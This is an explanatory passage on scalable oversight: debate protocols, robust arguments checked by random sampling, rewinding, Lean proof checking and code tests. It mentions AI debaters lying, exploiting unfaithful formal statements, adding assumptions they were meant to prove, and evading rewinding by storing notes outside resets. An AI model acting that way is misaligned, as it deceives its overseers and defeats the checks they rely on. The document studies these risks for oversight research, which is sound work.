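The theorem concerns how the number grows, and a version the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants. A looser check would also need far fewer answers. For example, about 290 are enough to measure a share near 75% to within five points, 19 times out of 20. But *K* limits how loose the check can be, since a small error at every step can add up to a large one in the conclusion.

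The debaters would also have to do the kind of exhaustive work that recursive debate was supposed to avoid. In the pull request example, the AI system that wrote the code would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is still recursive, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then challenges one subclaim's probability as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. Guan and Hou tried this format with small language models.

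In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's new probabilities with its previous one. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 20% chance, then gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply a 90% chance for the claim. The prover earns a reward if it said 20% was too low. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimate with the human judge's answer. Rewards grow each round, so this last comparison carries the largest reward.

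The example of the four logical subclaims shows why an obfuscated argument no longer benefits the prover. The estimator can detect that exactly one is false but can't identify which, so it reports that one is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. Suppose these subclaims are leaves and the prover bets that one of the estimates is too low. Three times in four, the judge finds that subclaim true and the prover gains 0.25. Otherwise, the judge finds it false and the prover loses 0.75. The prover gains nothing on average because it can't locate the flaw either.

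If all four subclaims are true, the same estimates are a lie. An honest prover can bet that 75% is too low for any of them and gain 0.25 every time. But in a chain of 1,024 true steps, a lying estimator can spread its doubt across the steps so that each looks 99.9% likely. The prover then gains only 0.001 for exposing a completely false estimate of the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such arguments with a condition they call stability. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, at every split, the main claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of having the wrong answer whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance. This must hold however the errors are connected.

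The last condition comes from the July 2026 revision of the paper. An earlier version defined stability with conditional probabilities, which take the other subclaims' answers as given, and this made its main theorem wrong. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of error. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies show a drug to be effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies are favourable. If 100 of those turn out to be flawed and count against the drug, the majority disappears. An estimator could assign a 40% chance to 100 randomly chosen favourable studies all being flawed. Each favourable study then has a 10% chance of being flawed, but the majority has a 40% chance of disappearing. The ratio is 4, and no other pattern of errors makes it larger, so ρ is 4.

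Stability affects what the protocol can guarantee for true claims but not for false ones:

| | The prover has a stable argument | The prover has only unstable arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | An honest prover can win against any estimator | The protocol may reject the claim |
| The claim is false | – | An honest estimator can win on average |

For true claims, the prover must also know the right answer to every subclaim it might have to defend. If neither condition holds, the protocol tends to reject claims. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability for usefulness, not safety.

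The guarantees concern average rewards in training, so a judge could still be misled about a particular question. They also become weaker as the argument gets deeper. With ρ equal to 4 and five rounds, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates before the reward for honesty is noticeable. If each claim had ten subclaims and the opponent picked one at random, training would need about 100,000 debates.

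The estimator may need many times as much computation as the prover, especially when each round has many subclaims. The theorem's bound includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim, which comes to 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Stability also limits how far errors in leaf judgments can spread. If people misjudge each leaf 0.1% of the time and ρ is 4, the claims one level up are wrong at most 0.4% of the time, and the claims three levels up at most 6.4%. After five levels the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing, so a stable argument can still be fragile if it has many levels. These limits assume the worst case, in which errors fall together in the most damaging way at every level. Independent errors would mostly cancel out in a large majority vote.

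### Robust arguments and random checks

Robustness is a condition on the whole argument, not each split. *How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers behind it change. Irving's ε limited errors across a whole distribution of questions, while this ε applies only to the answers that a particular argument uses.

If an argument is robust, the judge may not need a second AI system. Suppose one system claims to have worked out how people would answer thousands of questions and combined the answers into a conclusion. If the conclusion is false and the argument is 5% robust, the system must have misreported more than 5% of the answers. A person can check by answering a random sample of the questions and comparing. Each check has more than a 5% chance of finding a misreported answer, so 59 checks have more than a 95% chance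 of finding at least one.

The number of checks depends on how robust the argument is, not on how long it is:

| Share of answers that must be wrong for a false conclusion | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| More than 30% | 9 |
| More than 10% | 29 |
| More than 5% | 59 |
| More than 1% | 299 |
| More than 0.1% | 2,995 |

The judge must also know that the answers lead to the conclusion. *How to Avoid Debate* gives protocols in which the AI system proves this without the judge repeating the whole computation. No such shortcut works for every argument. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge must check every answer.

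Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, who wrote the paper, think it is natural to assume robustness when people give the answers. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking more people helps against random errors, but it doesn't make a long chain easier to check. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 claims to be true, and five people judge each one, giving 500 answers. Three wrong answers on the same claim are enough to change its majority and the conclusion. Those three are only 0.6% of the answers, so the judge would need about 500 random checks, as many as there are answers. To become robust, the argument needs other evidence for its conclusion.

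*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by using a developer's ability to save an AI system's state and restore it later. The system first commits to a complete record of the computation, including all the human answers it claims. To see part of the record, the checker restores the system to the moment of commitment and asks for that part alone. The system can't tailor its answer to the checker's other questions because it has no memory of them. Cross-examination relies on the same idea, but this method has no opponent.

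The method fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the developer doesn't reset. Otherwise, the number of human answers the checker needs depends only on the argument's robustness and the chance of error the developer will accept.

Guan and colleagues tested this on the digit images from the 2018 debate experiment. Their judge was again a neural network that received six pixels at a time, and it identified the digit correctly for 59.4% of random selections. A program gave the judge many selections from one image and labeled the image a 5, for example, if most of the judge's answers were "5".

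The largest computations used about 67 million verdicts (2 to the power of 26). At every size tested, from 256 verdicts upwards, the checker needed a median of 74 to 80 verdicts to keep the chance of accepting a false result below about one in a trillion. It needed so few because the median robustness was 30% to 32%, meaning that the system would typically have had to misreport nearly a third of the verdicts to produce a false result.

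The test was favourable because Guan and colleagues used only images for which the program accepted the right digit and was at least 12.5% robust with 256 verdicts. The pixels were also random, whereas debaters would have chosen misleading ones. As Guan and colleagues point out, the checker could have estimated the majority without any proof by sampling about the same number of verdicts itself. The method is useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the program does more with the answers than count them.

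### When the person is wrong too

The neural network often named the wrong digit, but the protocol checked only whether the AI system had reported the network's verdicts correctly. The theorems about doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and robust computations treat people the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that in this kind of work, human judgments define what is correct.

Robustness gives some protection against human mistakes. If an argument is 5% robust and people are wrong about 2% of its questions, correcting their answers wouldn't change the conclusion. This holds whether the mistakes are random or systematic, as long as they affect less than 5% of the argument's answers.

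But human mistakes reduce the number of answers an AI system has to misreport to support a false conclusion. Suppose the questions are fixed in advance and a false conclusion needs more than 5% of the answers to be wrong. Human mistakes may already make 2% of the answers wrong, so the system has to misreport only a little more than 3%. The judge then needs 99 random checks instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of catching a misreported answer.

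If people are wrong about 2% of the questions, a system that reports the truth will match their answers on all 99 random checks only about 14% of the time. To pass reliably, it would have to predict people's mistakes and repeat them.

Zhang and colleagues include the person's mistakes in the theorem. Their protocol, in which a person questions a single AI system, needs two numbers for each check. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

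1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by this probability after each successful check. If the developer wants to accept false claims at most 5% of the time, the person accepts the claim once the score reaches 20 (1 divided by 0.05). The person rejects the claim if any check fails or if time runs out first.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **False claims.** The chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most the chosen limit, whatever the AI system says and however it adapts to the person's questions.
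- **True claims.** The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds needed, of the chance that the system answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly.

Neither guarantee requires the rounds to be independent, but *c* must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the AI system has deliberately made a true answer confusing.

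Applying this to robust arguments shows how much the person's accuracy matters. Suppose the AI system always answers adequately, each check compares one randomly chosen answer, and the limit for accepting false claims is 5%:

| Person's error rate per check | 5% robust: checks needed | 5% robust: true claims accepted | 30% robust: checks needed | 30% robust: true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
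| 0.1% | 59 | At least 94% | 9 | At least 99% |
| 1% | 60 | At least 55% | 9 | At least 91% |
| 10% | 66 | At least 0.1% | 10 | At least 35% |

The number of checks barely changes as the person's error rate rises, but the guarantee that true claims will be accepted becomes much weaker. At a 10% error rate, about what experts had on single sentences in *FindTheFlaws*, almost any true claim supported by a 5% robust argument could be rejected. The actual acceptance rate may be higher, because a person who makes a mistake may still record a pass. A rule that allowed a few failed checks would reject fewer true claims, but it would need more checks to catch false ones.

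### Which arguments are robust?

The conclusion of a medical literature review can survive many wrong judgments about individual studies. If 400 of 600 studies favour a drug, people can misjudge as many as 99 of them without changing the majority. If 400 of the 600 were instead against the drug, someone claiming that most favoured it would have to misreport more than a sixth of the studies, and 17 random checks would find at least one misreported study about 95% of the time.

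At the other extreme, one invalid step can make a 600-step mathematical proof worthless, and 17 random checks would find that step less than 3% of the time. A single error can also make a contract worthless.

Counting wrong answers can make an argument look more robust than it is. Suppose 250 of the 400 favourable studies measured recovery with the same questionnaire, and people wrongly believe that the questionnaire is reliable. One misconception then produces 250 wrong answers, far more than it takes to overturn the majority. Before relying on an argument's robustness, a developer would have to ask how many answers could be wrong for the same reason.

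Sometimes a weaker claim is enough. Errors that would make an exact figure for the ledger total wrong can still leave a minimum correct, and a claim that no more than a certain number of an agent's actions were harmful is easier to support than a claim that none were.

Software often needs both kinds of argument. In prover-estimator debate, the system that wrote a pull request would supply many tests, so that the evidence is strong overall even if the estimator doubts each test a little. Those tests can support a claim that the code usually works. But a claim that no attacker can break in depends on every part of the code, and one flaw makes it false.

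Barnes and Christiano believe that arguments small enough or robust enough to check in this way can't justify many important decisions. They point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Part of the experts' confidence comes from experience with similar cases, and splitting the argument further doesn't pass that experience on to the judge.

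Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that the important problems might divide into those that depend on every subclaim being right, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, such as much of science. Debaters could then use prover-estimator debate for the noisy evidence and write the proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step.

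## Can a proof checker judge the leaf instead?

If a leaf claim is mathematical, a debater can write it in a formal language, attach a proof and have a proof checker verify it. A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Jargon, padding and confident wording don't affect the result, and the checker checks every line, however long the argument is.

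Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. People writing proofs can also call routines known as tactics, which work out the tedious parts. A small program called the kernel determines whether the finished proof is valid by checking each use of a rule. If a tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it.

### One step through Lean

Suppose a dispute has come down to the claim that the sum of two even integers is even. The debater submits this:

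```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that if two integers *a* and *b* are both even, then *a* + *b* is even. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself, so the second line writes *a* as *k* + *k* and the third writes *b* as *m* + *m*. The last line uses *k* + *m* as the number that equals *a* + *b* when added to itself. A tactic called omega proves that equation, and the kernel checks omega's proof along with the rest.

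If a debater claims that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, the proof checker will reject any proof they submit, however long or ingenious. But a rejection only shows that the submitted proof fails. To show that the claim is false, the opponent has to submit a proof of the opposite, and here a single counterexample such as 3 + 5 = 8 is enough. If neither side has a proof, the person has to judge the leaf.

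With a proof checker, the opponent also doesn't have to find the flaw. In the obfuscated argument about two secret primes, the debater would have to prove in Lean that each range of numbers contains no factor, and no such proof exists for a range that does contain one. But an honest debater can't establish a true claim that they are unable to prove.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge formalization fidelity, which is whether that statement means the same thing as the sentence the debaters were arguing about.

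The claim about primes between 5 and 10 is a simple case. Lean will accept a proof that there is one such prime if the formal range excludes 5, and a proof that there are two if it includes 5. A fully formal argument would still stop the dishonest debater, who would have to prove that the two ranges don't overlap. But if only the leaf is formal, a person has to notice which range the rest of the argument needs.

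Other mismatches are harder to see. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that subtracting natural numbers in Lean always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. In ordinary arithmetic, if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*. The same claim written in Lean for natural numbers looks identical but is false, and an opponent can disprove it with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3.

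*Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case, in a Lean statement that experts had marked as faithful. The statement formalizes a textbook exercise about permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. The exercise assumes that no object is moved by both of two permutations, and that doing one after the other returns every object to its original place. The task is to prove that neither permutation moves anything. The Lean version changed the first assumption to say that each object is moved by exactly one of the two. But an object that only one of them moves can't end up back in its place, so the two assumptions contradict each other. Lean accepts any conclusion from contradictory assumptions, so a proof of this theorem establishes nothing about permutations.

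Such mistakes can go unnoticed until an AI system exploits them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved number 124 in a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Aristotle had no reason to mislead anyone, but a dishonest debater would look for such statements, and training would reward it for finding them.

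The checker can also accept a claim that hasn't been proved. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one tactic report success even though no proof had passed the kernel. At least three published solutions by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A proof file can also contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap, or it can declare the disputed claim as an axiom. Whoever runs the debate would therefore have to specify the version of Lean, forbid gaps and list the permitted axioms in advance.

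### How often formal statements are unfaithful

Researchers have measured this mostly on benchmarks, which are collections of problems for testing AI systems. For *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), experts compared 859 human-written formal statements with the originals. The statements came from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of university exercises. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reviewed miniF2F separately.

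Two newer papers tested automatic translation. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.6-Terra translate and prove the contents of 20 research papers on mathematical optimization.

| Formal statements | Share unfaithful | Source |
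|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, written by people | 16.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| miniF2F, separate review | About 40% | Ospanov and colleagues |
| ProofNet, written by people | 38.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Textbook statements translated by an AI agent | At least 27% of those Lean could read | Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues |
| Research papers translated and proved by AI agents | 4.3% | Bai and colleagues |

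The two figures for miniF2F probably differ so much because the reviewers disagreed about what counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues rechecked 150 statements that Chen's experts had passed, under a stricter rule that a formal statement must restate the original apart from differences a reader can see at a glance. Of these, 56 failed, but 36 of the failures could be shown equivalent to the original with further argument, and 12 relied on a reading or an assumption that the text didn't state. Only 8, or about 5% of the 150, were not equivalent.

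For a leaf claim, the strict rule is more cautious than necessary, because proving a formal statement that assumes less than the original, or concludes more, also proves the original. If the disputed claim is that every even number above 100 has some property, a proof for every even number would settle it, but a proof for every multiple of 4 wouldn't. Zhao and colleagues let a system keep a harmless change only if the system also proves in Lean that the new statement implies a more literal version. A person then has to compare only the literal version with the text.

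The newest models make far fewer translation errors. *Beyond Compilation* tests GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 judging fidelity. The judge accepted 83% of the statements from each, compared with 21% from GPT-5.2 working in the same way. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that Lean could read, but a closer review found real translation errors in only four. Two AI models did that review, and one was Claude Opus 5.5, so it was partly checking its own work. The count of four also leaves out any errors in translations the judge accepted.

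Feedback from Lean can hide mistranslations. When the GPT-5.2 agent could see Lean's error messages, Lean could read many more of its translations, but nearly half of the gain came from statements that failed the fidelity test. An error message points to a fault in the code, and the easiest repair may change the statement's meaning.

### How well people and models notice

People who know Lean often disagree about whether a translation is faithful. Three reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* independently judged the same translations, and any two of them agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. Some disagreements were about what counts as stating something. For example, one textbook statement asserted a property that Lean attaches automatically to a certain kind of object. Two reviewers rejected a translation that left the property implicit, and the third accepted it.

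AI judges are about as good, but their mistakes depend on how people use them:

- **A yes-or-no verdict.** The best models that Chen and colleagues tested were right 85.8% of the time.
- **Two models that must both approve.** In *Beyond Compilation*, this rule matched the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. It rejected some faithful statements but seldom accepted an unfaithful one.
- **A search for specific kinds of error.** Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a description of each kind. It found 91% of the errors, but about three quarters of its warnings were false alarms.
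- **A part-by-part comparison.** Zhao and colleagues had a model match every assumption and conclusion in the text with one in the Lean code. By their strict rule, it missed 22% of unfaithful statements, while the same model missed 36% when it judged each statement as a whole.

One error that a model overlooked when judging as a whole was a missing pair of brackets. In the problem, the five terms *a*, *a* + *d* and so on up to *a* + 4*d* add up to 70. Without the brackets, Lean summed only the *a*'s and then added a single *kd*.

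In these studies the reviewers worked without an opponent. In a debate, the opponent could point to the missing brackets, and the judge would have to decide only whether they change the sum. The opponent can sometimes even use Lean to expose the mismatch. In the exercise about permutations, it could prove that the two assumptions contradict each other, and the judge wouldn't have to read the original code at all. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated this kind of test. Their programs looked through about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks and raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the programs could certify a defect mechanically, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions could never hold. (The versions overlap, so the same defect may appear more than once.)

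The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, plan to use the AI prover AlphaProof in a similar way, alongside human review. If the Lean version of an open problem has an easy proof, it probably isn't the problem its author meant to state.

These methods work best on statements that are plainly broken. A formal statement can be true, provable and consistent, and still mean something slightly different from the leaf claim. Someone then has to judge whether the two mean the same thing. That is another leaf claim, and a layperson who doesn't know Lean can judge it only with the debaters' help.

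### What Lean checked in the proofs of 2026

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, every smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere, meaning that some map between the two is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal theorem is the negation of the conjecture. Lean therefore verified that at least one exception exists.

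OpenAI's six accompanying papers go further, describing, for instance, infinitely many exceptions and the exact value of a geometric quantity. According to OpenAI's release note, the formal theorem doesn't cover these results, so mathematicians have to read the papers to check them. The lead paper and the Lean proof also use different methods to show that an exception exists, so the Lean proof confirms the paper's conclusion but not its argument.

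People needed to read very little to know what Lean had proved. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counts 327,902 lines of Lean in the release. The final statement is only a few lines long and adapts Mathlib's version of the conjecture. The auditors read those lines and confirmed that the settings allowed only three standard axioms. They also want to inspect the definitions inside the proof, but these matter less for fidelity because a badly chosen one can't change the meaning of a final statement built from Mathlib's terms.

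OpenAI had released ten other results with Lean proofs in August. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that checking the translation means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem.

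They separate three things that are easy to confuse: the theorem Lean checked, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement the announcement describes. Lean settles only the first. In the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem in geometry, one reviewer asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed for anyone to check fully. So the Lean proof can be complete while the written proof of the same result still has gaps.

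People can also misread the ordinary-language side. In an early review of another chapter, the reviewers objected that an argument had a probability the wrong way round. The formula was about the probability of failure, which the paper marked with a bar over a letter, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and they withdrew it after seeing the original. A judge comparing a formal statement with a leaf claim likewise needs to see the claim exactly as the debater wrote it.

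A second proof by someone else gives some protection against a mistranslation. One of the August results disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, disproved it separately with a different pair of groups, so the conclusion no longer depends on OpenAI's formal statement. OpenAI's stronger theorem gives an infinite family of such groups, and Zhou's proof doesn't confirm that part.

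Reading the statements becomes a bottleneck when there are many of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in October 2026. They write that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

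Researchers can make this reading easier by listing the differences. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that matches results in the paper with their Lean versions. According to one entry, a formal definition requires every point in a graph to have at least seven connections, while the paper requires only five. The difference is harmless because every random graph in the paper meets the stricter requirement. Debate rules could require a debater to provide such a list with each formal proof, and the opponent could attack any omission.

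### Checking a whole argument step by step

A debater could also submit an entire argument tree to the checker. Albert Jiang and colleagues took an early step toward this in 2023 with a method called *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. Zhang and colleagues write in their paper on interactive proofs that the method turns an informal proof into formal subgoals, and a proof checker then tests each one exactly. They add that the formal theorem may still differ from the informal claim.

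Newer systems do this for whole documents. The agents in *Paper2Lean* first list every definition, lemma and theorem in a paper and record which depend on which. One agent then writes each statement in Lean, a second compares it with the paper, and a third repairs any mismatch. After that, the statements normally don't change. A planner divides each proof into smaller goals, and a prover tries to prove them. If the prover fails, Lean's error messages go back to the planner. An item is finished only when no gaps remain.

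The result looks much like an argument tree, except that Lean also checks that the subclaims together imply the main claim. In the argument about the Chinese ban, Ought's judges missed a gap between the subclaims and the main claim. Lean would not accept the main claim until someone had proved the missing link.

The agents completed all 20 papers, with 494 separate items and about 111,000 lines of Lean in the corrected version. Two experts then reviewed each paper and found 473 items faithful. The 21 unfaithful items had all passed Lean's check and were concentrated in seven papers. In the worst of these, a quarter of the items were unfaithful.

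Some of the trouble came from an exception to the rule that statements stay fixed. The agents could add an assumption if the prover failed repeatedly and the planner decided one was missing. Sometimes this restored a condition the paper had left implicit, but in one case the agents assumed key facts they were supposed to prove. A debater who can't prove a leaf claim has the same temptation to add assumptions, so the two sides should agree on the formal statement before anyone starts the proof.

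*Fyan*, the system by Zhao and colleagues, is stricter because neither its prover nor the people who advise it can edit the statement. It proved 86 of the 143 theorems (60%) in the FormalTCS benchmark, while a general-purpose agent with the same model proved 69. The benchmark supplied the formal statements, so these figures measure only how well each system proves them. They aren't directly comparable with *Paper2Lean*'s complete success, because that system used a different model, started from published proofs and had a library of background results prepared for the subject.

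Splitting an argument also lets mistakes spread. If the system accepts an unfaithful definition near the start, it can prove hundreds of later results about the wrong object, and Lean will accept all of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider a missed error much worse than a false alarm, which requires only another attempt at the translation.

A formal proof may also use different steps from the text to reach each result. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), 14 reviewers who knew Lean and geometry rated how closely formal proofs followed the steps in Euclid's *Elements*. Using different steps hardly matters for a leaf claim, because any valid proof shows that the claim is true, but it does matter if the dispute is about whether the debater's own reasoning was sound.

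### Which leaves can be formalized

The method needs a claim with an exact meaning and a proof from agreed assumptions. Many leaf claims have only part of this:

| Leaf claim | What Lean could check | What would remain for a person |
|---|---|---|
| There is one prime between 5 and 10 | The whole claim | Whether the range includes 5 |
| One step of a simulation follows from the last | The whole claim | Whether the rules describe the right system |
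| Entry 700 in the ledger is £240 | Nothing useful | Reading the ledger |
| The tub doesn't overflow when air escapes from the iceberg | That this follows from the law of buoyancy | Whether the law and the description fit the tub |
| Most of the published papers support an assumption | The count and any mathematics in the papers | Whether each paper is sound and relevant |
| A sentence in a contract is right | Very little | Almost all of it |

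The contract is the hardest case because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, people's judgment defines the right answer. Someone could write a formal definition of a good contract sentence, but judging whether that definition captures what people want would be as hard as judging the sentence itself.

The iceberg example is more typical. Lean could confirm that a floating object displaces the same volume of water before and after the air escapes, if its weight stays the same and the law of buoyancy holds. The debaters would have to define "displacement" once, which would stop the dishonest debater from switching between its meanings. But the judge would still have to accept that the air's own weight is too small to matter, which Lean can't establish without measurements.

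Software lies in between. A debater can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but people have to write the specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system core with a formal proof of correctness, where it took many rounds of revision to make the specification match what the system was meant to do. In the pull request example, a debater could use Lean to prove that a function returns the right value for every input if the library behaves as documented, but not to establish which version of the library the production system runs.

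## Can running the code settle the leaf instead?

Most disputes about software never reach a formal proof, but the judge can often settle them by running the program. A run is usually cheap, and confident wording doesn't change its output. How much it settles depends on the claim:

| Leaf claim | What running code can show |
|---|---|
| This function returns 7 on this input | Whether it is true |
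| 83 is a factor of 8,051 | Whether it is true, with one division |
| These two programs give different outputs on some input | That it is true, if someone supplies such an input |
| This function is right for every input | That it is false, if someone supplies an input on which it fails |

For the last two claims, running the code can establish the opposite only if there are few enough inputs to try them all. Someone also has to find the input that settles the claim. In the obfuscated argument about two secret primes, the opponent could win with a single division but can't find the factor to divide by.

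### A bug that ends in one test run

Suppose an AI system has written this Python function and claims that it returns the median of any non-empty list of numbers:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item halfway along. The opponent objects that this is wrong for lists with an even number of items, where the median is the average of the two middle items. The author denies there is a problem. The opponent then picks the list 2, 5, 7, 9, whose median is 6, and the author has to say what the function returns.

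If the author says the function returns 6, that is the leaf claim. The judge can check it by running the function, without having to read the code. The function returns 7, so the opponent wins.

The author could do better by admitting that the function returns 7 and arguing that 7 is a median. Python's statistics library has a median function that returns the higher of the two middle values. Running the code again couldn't settle this, because both sides would already agree on the output. The judge would have to decide from the task which kind of median it requires.

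### One failure against a thousand passes

The function is right for every list with an odd number of items, so a thousand tests on such lists would all pass even though the general claim is false. One run on the list 2, 5, 7, 9 refutes the claim.

A debater who defends "this code is correct" therefore needs an argument that the tests cover the cases that matter. A coverage tool can help with part of this by reporting which lines of a program the tests ran, but testing the median function on a single list of three numbers runs every line and misses the bug. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never reach the relevant code from tests that run it but check too little. Instead of coverage, *CodeAssay* (2026) uses mutation testing, which involves planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. This is better evidence, though it checks only for the faults someone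 thought to plant.

In an ordinary debate, the opponent can name an untested case, and if the code fails on it, running the code decides the debate. If the opponent finds no failure, a person has to judge whether the untested cases matter. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator assesses the argument first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a reviewer who hasn't found a bug can often still tell from a program's structure where bugs are likely, and ask for tests there. If the debate ends at a claim about those tests, a person still has to judge it.

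Many objections to code don't come with an input to run. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI reviewer objected to 20 of 150 programs that had passed all their tests. A second model tried to turn each objection into concrete inputs, but produced no valid input for nine of them. The experimenters ran the other 11 programs and their reference solutions on the inputs, and the outputs differed for two programs and agreed for nine. A debate could require the opponent to supply an input, but this would also exclude sound objections when the opponent suspects a bug but can't trigger it.

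### How often tests give the wrong verdict

Coding benchmarks usually use tests to decide whether a program is correct, so audits of these benchmarks measure how accurate the tests are. *AetherCode* (2025) rates a set of tests by the share of correct programs it passes and the share of incorrect programs it fails. The original tests in CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, pass about 18.5% of incorrect programs, according to *CodeContests-O* (2026). An improved set passes 9.1% of incorrect programs and fails 10.6% of correct ones.

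Most audits instead report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the programs' author makes mistakes. Suppose the tests pass every right program and 10% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 programs are wrong, 80 of the 280 that pass are wrong, or 29%. If only 200 are wrong, the share falls to 20 out of 820, or 2%.

Several audits looked at AI agents that repair real software. In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the agent gets a program and a description of a fault, and its repair counts as correct if it passes tests the agent hasn't seen, which usually come from the original human fix. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for requirements that a passing repair violated and write tests to expose the violations. They kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second agent rejected tests that required more than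 the task did.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a similar collection used for training. They counted a repair as wrong only if two AI models judged it wrong and running the code showed that the repair broke something that had worked before.

Two other studies used short, self-contained programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote new test inputs for problems from the contest site AtCoder, without seeing the human submissions they were testing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took AI repairs that had passed a benchmark's tests and submitted them to the fuller tests on the programming site LeetCode.

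| Programs that had passed their tests | Share found wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to short programs | 1.9% of 216 | *Precise Debugging Benchmark* |
| Human submissions to AtCoder | 2.9% of 20,375 | Xie and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% of 805 | Yao and colleagues |
| SWE-Gym | 26.1% of 1,854 | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% of 751 | Yao and colleagues |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% of 2,848 | Yao and colleagues |

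Contest problems specify the required output exactly, which probably explains part of the difference. But the figures also depend on how thoroughly the auditors searched. The 2.9% figure comes from one AI agent's findings, and it rose to at least 4.4% when Xie and colleagues combined the findings of five agents. In SWE-Gym, another 37.3% of the passing repairs remained undetermined.

Auditors can disagree widely about the same tests. Datacurve had an AI judge decide whether repairs solved their tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company found that the tests in its own benchmark, DeepSWE, accepted wrong programs only 0.3% of the time. An AI judge that reads a repair may miss bugs that an agent finds by searching for a failing input. But Yao's agents may have enforced requirements that the task only implied.

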